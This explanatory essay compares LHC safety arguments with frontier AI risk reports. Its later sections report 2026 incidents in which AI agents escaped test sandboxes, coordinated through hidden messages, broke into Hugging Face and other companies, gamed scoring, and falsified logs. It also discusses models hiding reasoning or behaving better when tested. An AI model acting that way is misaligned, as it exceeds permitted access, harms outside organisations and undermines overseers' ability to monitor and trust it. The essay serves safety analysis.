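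If stable, neutral black holes exist, the danger depends on how fast they grow. With seven or more dimensions of space and time, a black hole would need billions of years to harm the Earth. With five or six, it could grow much faster, and Johnson cites an estimate of about 300,000 years for five dimensions. In that case, however, cosmic rays would also have made black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast, neutral ones. These stars would have collapsed long ago, but astronomers can still see them.

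As with the barriers of a chemical plant, three arguments leave much less doubt than one only if no single mistake can defeat them all. The first two arguments rely on related physics, but a mistake that defeats the first makes the second more likely to hold. If physicists are wrong about Hawking radiation, they are probably also wrong about how black holes lose their charge. Stable black holes would then stay charged, and the Earth would already have stopped billions of them. The argument from dense stars relies on different evidence, although the same two people worked out all three.

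This history could suggest that CERN had decided on its answer in advance. John Ellis, who led the 2008 safety review, later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion" with no scientific motivation, though he thought the public had a right to them. Four of the review's five authors worked in CERN's theory division, and by CERN's count about half the world's particle physicists use the laboratory, so disinterested experts were hard to find. But the last argument could have failed. If there had been no dense stars in the sky, Giddings and Mangano could not have ruled out the danger this way, and the stars' absence would have been alarming.

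### Would this reasoning forbid everything?

Ord and colleagues argue that a small chance of error could count against running a collider without also counting against dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, but no plausible mechanism links pencils to the end of the world. Not dropping the pencil therefore seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out.

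The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed made the same objection when he told the New York Times that there was a minuscule chance the LHC might make dragons that would eat people, since quantum mechanics gives almost any event some probability. Johnson calls this a straw man, because it applies equally to cigarettes and anything else. Critics of the LHC were worried about a particular mechanism that physicists themselves had described in journals.

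Ord and colleagues also asked whether their argument undermines itself, since their own paper might contain a mistake. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, and a reader thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that this figure is right and Ord and colleagues are wrong. If the reader gives the other 10 per cent to a risk of one in a million, the overall risk is still about one in ten million, or 100 times the reported figure.

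It is harder to estimate P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues admitted that people have very little idea what value to give it. For the LHC, they supposed that society would accept an expected loss of up to 1,000 deaths and that the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. For the risk to be acceptable, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overconfident to assume so low a figure without an argument for it, and concluded that the LHC's safety report should not be the final assessment of its safety.

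Physicists can argue that a disaster would be unlikely even if a safety calculation were wrong, because other conditions would also have to hold. For strangelets, these are the four conditions in the Brookhaven review. If each has a one in ten chance and they are independent, then P(X|not A), the probability of disaster given a flawed calculation, is one in 10,000. With a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw, the expected loss would be about 2,000 deaths. If each condition has a one in 100 chance instead, the expected loss would be about 0.2 deaths. Neither set of guesses is obviously unreasonable, and the conditions are not fully independent because they all depend on the same incomplete theory of how quarks behave in bulk.

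Although the formula cannot show that the LHC was dangerous, it does show that a calculated limit of two in a billion is not enough by itself to establish safety, because the answer depends mostly on judgements outside the calculation. Jaffe and colleagues would largely agree. They wrote that no limit is possible if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics, and that the laws of nature should not break down in bizarre ways in conditions only slightly different from familiar ones. They considered the theoretical case sufficient and the cosmic-ray limits a supplement. Kent did not try to refute this position, but he pointed out that Brookhaven had not originally presented the case to the public this way.

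CERN responded by avoiding numbers. Giddings and Mangano wrote that there was no risk "of any significance whatsoever", and Ellis and colleagues restated this as "no conceivable danger". In 2007 CERN's chief scientist said that its officials had been instructed to describe the probability as zero. Mangano did once mention a probability below 10^-40 in a talk, but it was the chance that one particular white dwarf would have survived if dangerous black holes were possible. The chance that the LHC would destroy the Earth is a different quantity, because it also depends on whether the models of black holes and white dwarfs are right.

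CERN had a reason for this caution, since people often mistake an upper limit for an estimate. Rees once put the risk from the LHC at no more than one in 50 million, and later told Ellis that he had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk. But zero is also a probability, and the hardest one to justify, because an official who says "zero" may be reporting the result of a calculation correctly while leaving out the chance that the calculation is wrong.

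### What running the colliders can show

The Earth's survival since the colliders started is poor evidence that they are safe. By the 3/n rule, 15 years without a disaster are compatible with a risk as high as one in five a year. Counting collisions instead of years strengthens the evidence only a little. Dar and colleagues noted that an earlier CERN experiment had already produced about two trillion collisions of heavy nuclei, as many as RHIC would in 100 years. Even if those collisions had been exactly like RHIC's, the absence of a disaster would still have been compatible with a one in four chance of disaster during RHIC's first ten years. The selection effect weakens this evidence further, because nobody would be left to record a failure. And a black hole that needed 300,000 years to consume the Earth would have had no noticeable effect yet.

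Measurements from the colliders are much more useful. Before RHIC started, one theory held that strangelets might form as a hot, dense cloud of quarks cooled. Ellis and colleagues reported that RHIC's data contradicted this theory, because the cloud fell apart within 10^-23 seconds and contained too little of the material that strangelets need. The particles emerged in the proportions expected at about 1.6 trillion degrees, which is far too hot for something as fragile as a strangelet. Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of making one to that of producing an ice cube in a furnace. The LHC's collisions would be at least as hot and contain even less of the necessary material, so strangelets should be less likely there than at RHIC.

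In their argument from the Moon, the Brookhaven reviewers assumed that collisions of iron nuclei, which are common on the lunar surface, resemble collisions of gold nuclei. RHIC also tested this assumption by later colliding copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the same furnace model described the results. These findings are better evidence than our survival because they could have contradicted the safety argument without killing anyone.

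Ellis and colleagues expected the LHC's first 1,000 collisions of heavy nuclei to be enough for an initial test of the furnace model. That is a tiny fraction of a normal run, so physicists could check one of the assumptions behind their safety case almost as soon as they switched on the beams. Kent had wanted RHIC's operators to do more theoretical work, and perhaps a programme of cautious trial experiments, before they ran the collider in full. He thought this could almost certainly have lowered the limits on the risk substantially, though with some delay.

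## Frontier AI: "very low but not negligible" and the test escapes of 2026

CERN instructed its officials to describe the risk from its collider as zero. Anthropic, which develops frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models), has been more careful. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described one risk from the company's models as "very low, but not completely negligible". This was the risk that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, would act on its own in a way that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe.

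Nine months later, AI agents that the rival company OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into another company's computers. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed similar incidents. By August, Anthropic had changed its description of the risk from "very low" to "low".

### What the 2025 estimate rested on

The first report mainly concerned the model Claude Opus 4. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument before publication. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists three general claims behind the argument: Opus 4 was too unreliable to carry out complicated plans, and often made clear errors on tasks that took more than a few tens of minutes; it could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, even when told to; and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one interaction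 to the next. Anthropic also considered nine ways in which a model might contribute to a later catastrophe, such as corrupting the training data of later models, and judged that each added little risk.

Anthropic's evidence included tests of the model's abilities, its behaviour in public use, and exercises in which auditors looked for flaws that researchers had planted in other models. None of this gives a measured failure rate like those engineers have for pumps or jet engines. Bowman and colleagues avoided the term "safety case", a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, because they thought it might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a level fixed in advance. "Very low" was therefore a judgement made without a set threshold.

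Two of the three claims were about what Opus 4 could not do. Such claims are a sound reason to think a weak model is safe, but they become less convincing as models become more capable.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of the limited abilities of Opus 4 and experience with earlier models, but it listed three significant problems with the argument and nine minor ones. Monitoring relies heavily on the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. METR thought a model could learn to pursue unwanted goals without mentioning them there. It also thought Opus 4 might recognise when it was being tested and behave better then, which would undermine the tests for misalignment.

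During the review, METR also asked Anthropic how much training might have taught the model to keep revealing thoughts out of its chain of thought. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure to do this had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had interviewed only one employee to check the company's answers, so it may have missed other mistakes.

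### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic repeated the assessment as it built more capable models.

| Date | Main models | Anthropic's description of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
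| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "Low" in the summary, corrected to "very low" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 relied on experience with earlier models, tests for misalignment, and the claim that the model could not undermine those tests. METR again agreed with the report's conclusion but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

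A few weeks of use can show that a model does not often cause obvious trouble, but they reveal little about the risk of a rare catastrophe. The record was also less clean than METR knew. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's system during a test in January. The intrusion was in Anthropic's own logs, but nobody noticed it until August. METR's statement about public use was still correct, because the incident happened in testing.

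METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical, concluding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that models automating research posed a very low risk of catastrophe. This does not mean METR thought the risk was high.

When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April, it admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think they made that model dangerous, but wrote that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". In June the company described the risk from Mythos 5 as "low" in one part of a document and "very low" in another. On 25 June it corrected "low" to "very low". Neither phrase was defined by a number, so readers could not have worked out from the evidence which was right.

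In August the company did move to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still considered it "very unlikely" that its models had severe misalignment that was both widespread and undiscovered. It gave four arguments for this, two supporting a rating of "unlikely" and two supporting only "somewhat unlikely".

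Like the three arguments about black holes, these four are much stronger together only if no single mistake can defeat them all. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could defeat all four, and Anthropic lists such behaviour among the limitations of its assessment.

Outside scrutiny of the August report was limited. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter article *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust that oversees Anthropic could have asked for an external review but did not. METR published a review in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called their work "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review, though METR says that it changed no conclusions. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,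 METR doubted the method but agreed that the risk was low.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer by themselves. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that each agent ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep it away from the internet and the company's own systems. OpenAI also meant to isolate the agents from each other, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside inquiry by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research.

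OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to learn what the models could do without them, which made the sandbox more important. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had tested and validated the sandbox. But many sandboxes relied on the same internal service to install software, and from May onwards agents in training used that service to leave messages for one another.

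| Date | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the messages and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the messages were |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and those on call advised that they did not need to stop it |
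| 4–5 July | The shared service failed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | They took it offline, closed the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | No alarm stopped them |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets | OpenAI did not connect its tests with the intrusion until 20 July |
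| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion it had detected | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the tests and traced the Hugging Face attack to their agents |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. About 1,200 agents had used the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how ExploitGym scored their answers. Many believed the scoring included a check they needed to bypass. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

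On 27 June the staff who investigated knew that agents were using the shared service to communicate and to move through the network. The alert may have seemed less serious because some hacking is expected in a test of hacking ability. Stopping that run might only have delayed the breach, since the agents later used a different weakness. A longer halt to investigate why supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages would have had a better chance of preventing it. The work continued after a barrier had failed without causing serious harm, as it had with the Shuttle's damaged seals.

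The 5 July repair had a similar fault. It dealt with a known weakness and happened to erase the messages, but it did not change the conditions that had led agents to look for weaknesses. The agents found another weakness within a day of the tests resuming.

OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas before both Shuttle disasters NASA had put it on the engineers who wanted to stop.

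### Many attempts on the same barrier

Engineers usually estimate how often a barrier fails from how often it is needed. This works for a relief valve, but it may not work for a capable AI agent, which may look for the barrier's weak points when it cannot complete a task. The test used ExploitGym, whose 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of them probably impossible. Those 198 tasks were 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

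OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. Suppose that 20,000 agents each had an independent one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86 per cent. A sandbox that looks very secure when tested with one agent may therefore be likely to fail when thousands are running.

If the agents had been unable to communicate, the one or two that got out might have done little damage. Because they shared what they found, one agent's success could help hundreds of others. The shared service was thus a common cause of failure for the barrier between agents and the barrier around them all, although the two seem separate.

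OpenAI already had software that monitored the chains of thought of many models in training, but it was not running on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But engineers reached this conclusion after they knew about the incident, so it is weaker evidence than a warning given at the time.

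### Tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have reached the internet. On 30 July it announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The search had missed some records, including that of the January incident with Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of many kinds and found no other case as serious as these four.

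All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error left it connected. The sessions involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, which describes the company's filing for its stock market listing. In one, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and read someone's personal information.

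KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists two more cases. On 5 August, Meta said that its Muse model had hacked another company during testing by Irregular, a security startup. Meta also blamed a configuration error. On 18 September, Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

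Specialist testing firms can do better work than a developer's own staff, and they learn from each client. But if several developers use the same few firms, one wrong setting can expose many models to the internet at once. Anthropic's four incidents are therefore closer to one repeated failure than to four independent ones, just as the three meltdowns at Fukushima had a single cause. Correcting the setting might have prevented all four, but it would not have helped at OpenAI, where agents got past controls that staff had deliberately set up.

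### Deployed models and models under test

These incidents do not directly contradict the estimates for models in public use. OpenAI's agents ran without the instructions, filters and automatic reviewers used in its products, and the research model behind most of the attack was never intended for release. In a test that OpenAI devised afterwards, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold in some cases.

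That is a large improvement, but it may not be enough when agents can help each other. If the reduction applied evenly to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have taken part, and one agent was enough to start the main message board.

The incidents are much stronger evidence about containment. Developers use sandboxes to study models that may be dangerous, including ones they have not yet made safe. If the sandbox is unreliable, the most hazardous period may be before release, when the company is still finding out what a model can do. Anthropic's August report lists sandboxing during training and testing among the company's protections, so the failures affect one part of its argument, even if they leave the rest intact.

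The breach also showed that serious harm doesn't require the kind of model that was the 2025 report's main concern. Anthropic had been reassured by the absence of dangerous goals that lasted from one interaction to the next, but OpenAI's agents were apparently trying to pass a test. A model without lasting dangerous goals could still break into a company because its task was impossible and other agents had found a way.

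### Security lapse or warning

Ordinary security failures can explain some of the incidents. Anthropic told Congress that its own incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", though Nathan Calvin, in criticisms that Mowshowitz reprinted, said the company later retreated from that letter. The explanation fits those incidents fairly well, since Claude had been told that everything it could reach was simulated, and Anthropic found no evidence that Claude pursued goals beyond its assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

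It fits the Hugging Face breach less well. Poor security, including passwords and other credentials that users had left exposed online, made the attack easier. But Wijk and colleagues found agents that recognised the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. One stopped because it doubted it had permission, then continued when another agent posted "GO". Other agents in the same test refused to take part.

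Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* that OpenAI's announcement was publicity first and an admission second. A company that sells powerful models may benefit from a frightening story about them. But Hugging Face had reported the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. OpenAI also gave the outside investigators more than a thousand records of what the agents did. These were so long, however, that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

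OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot". The best evidence for this view comes from a training run that contributed to the model responsible. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and communicated without permission during the run, and that training had rewarded some successful cheating. If the process that makes models more capable also encourages this behaviour, later models may do it more skilfully. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, complained that few people seemed ready to face the implications.

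The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful, small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the records they examined. Anthropic's argument in 2025 relied on Opus 4 being unable to cover its tracks reliably. OpenAI's agents were still far from being able to do this, since they described their deceptions openly in their chains of thought. They mainly targeted the automatic scoring, and OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not alter the logs its monitors use. The evidence is a stronger reason to worry about the trend than to conclude that monitoring has already failed.

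A more hopeful interpretation is that disclosure and correction are working. OpenAI published a detailed account within six weeks and let the outside investigators work at its offices for six days. Aviation became safer partly by investigating accidents this way. But Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) shows that other companies had been pressing for an explanation, and Google disclosed its incidents only after a newspaper asked about them.

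The outside inquiry was also narrower than an air crash investigation. Wijk and colleagues studied how the agents behaved, but did not verify OpenAI's report or examine its planned remedies. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. A commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation* called for investigators to have access like the NTSB's, required by law if necessary. The investigators defended their conclusions, but admitted that they had weighed the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future.

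### Pauses and safety cases

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped work on the research model behind the attack. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the breach and early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. When it published its report on 26 August, it was still holding back its largest planned training run. Anthropic suspended some tests and its riskier training environments.

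These measures did not prevent another escape in September, when an internal OpenAI model got past its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control*. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models, which it said put it at a competitive disadvantage. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

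On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, covering technical safeguards, working practices and how the company investigates incidents. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and conceded that safety cases for AI training would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

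The proposal would move the safety argument to before training starts, when it can still affect the decision, but would not ensure that the argument is correct. A safety case for the July tests would presumably have relied on the sandbox that OpenAI had tested, and would have been wrong for the same reason. It might still have helped if it had been required to list everything the sandboxes shared and to specify in advance when to stop, which whoever was on call had to decide on 27 June.

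A safety case also needs a definition of "acceptably safe". Britain's Health and Safety Executive publishes levels of risk it will not tolerate, and aircraft regulators set a limit for each catastrophic failure. If AI developers keep describing risk as "low" or "very low", a reviewer can disagree with the argument but cannot show that it fails to meet a standard.

By November Anthropic faced criticism from people who wanted it to go much further. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed a statement about the risks the company was taking. The statement appeared the day before Anthropic's record stock market listing on 19 November. The Center for AI Safety led the statement and also publishes Hiscott and Hendrycks's newsletter.

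On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and was moving over 100 more employees to safety and security work. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

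Hours later OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how far AI systems may surpass human intelligence and requiring safeguards before each new threshold. Both companies wanted common rules, partly so that companies that slowed down would not lose out to competitors that didn't. Amodei proposed a law requiring developers to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. In early December these were still proposals, and the pauses were voluntary.

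### Which data could support a number

Anthropic's searches come closest to providing an accident rate, but the rate depends heavily on what one counts. Three incidents in 141,000 tests is one in 47,000. Four in 481 million records is one in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower. The 481 million records include a great many in which the model had no opportunity to attack anything. The 141,000 tests include some in which the model may not have had internet access, and the search missed others in which it did.

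METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, faked results or broke out of test environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such behaviour is therefore not confined to one company. Its rate cannot be calculated from these incidents, because nobody has published how many hours agents worked under comparable conditions or how many similar incidents went unnoticed.

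Developers could estimate a useful rate of containment failures if they recorded how long agents ran in each kind of sandbox, every escape attempt, and every success, and counted repeated escapes through one shared fault as a single cause. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 comparable test runs without an escape would support a failure rate no higher than one in 1,000 per run. But the runs would have to involve models of similar ability, and Anthropic went from Opus 4 to Mythos 5 in about a year. A record built up with one model may therefore not apply to the next, whereas airlines can learn from decades of flying similar aircraft.

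Companies can test their monitors more quickly by planting incidents for them to find. If a monitor catches all of 300 varied and realistic examples, its miss rate is probably no higher than 1 per cent. But it will also miss any incident in work it does not cover. If it covers 90 per cent of the work and catches 99 per cent of the incidents there, it will miss about 11 per cent overall, nearly all of them in the uncovered work. Anthropic acknowledged in its October filing that its monitoring does not cover every deployment.

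None of these figures would give the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on how often an escape leads to one. The companies have reported about ten intrusions or escapes, none of them catastrophic. Even if all ten were independent, that record would be compatible with as many as one in four such incidents being catastrophic. The true proportion is probably far lower, because the agents were mostly trying to complete tests and did not reach systems on which lives depended. But that judgement depends on how the agents behave and what they can reach, and both may change with the next model.

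Studying near misses would help more than waiting for worse accidents. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent experts investigate the most serious ones, with enough access to run the models involved and study their training data. If OpenAI had kept a record of incidents, it could have started with the notes that agents left each other in May.
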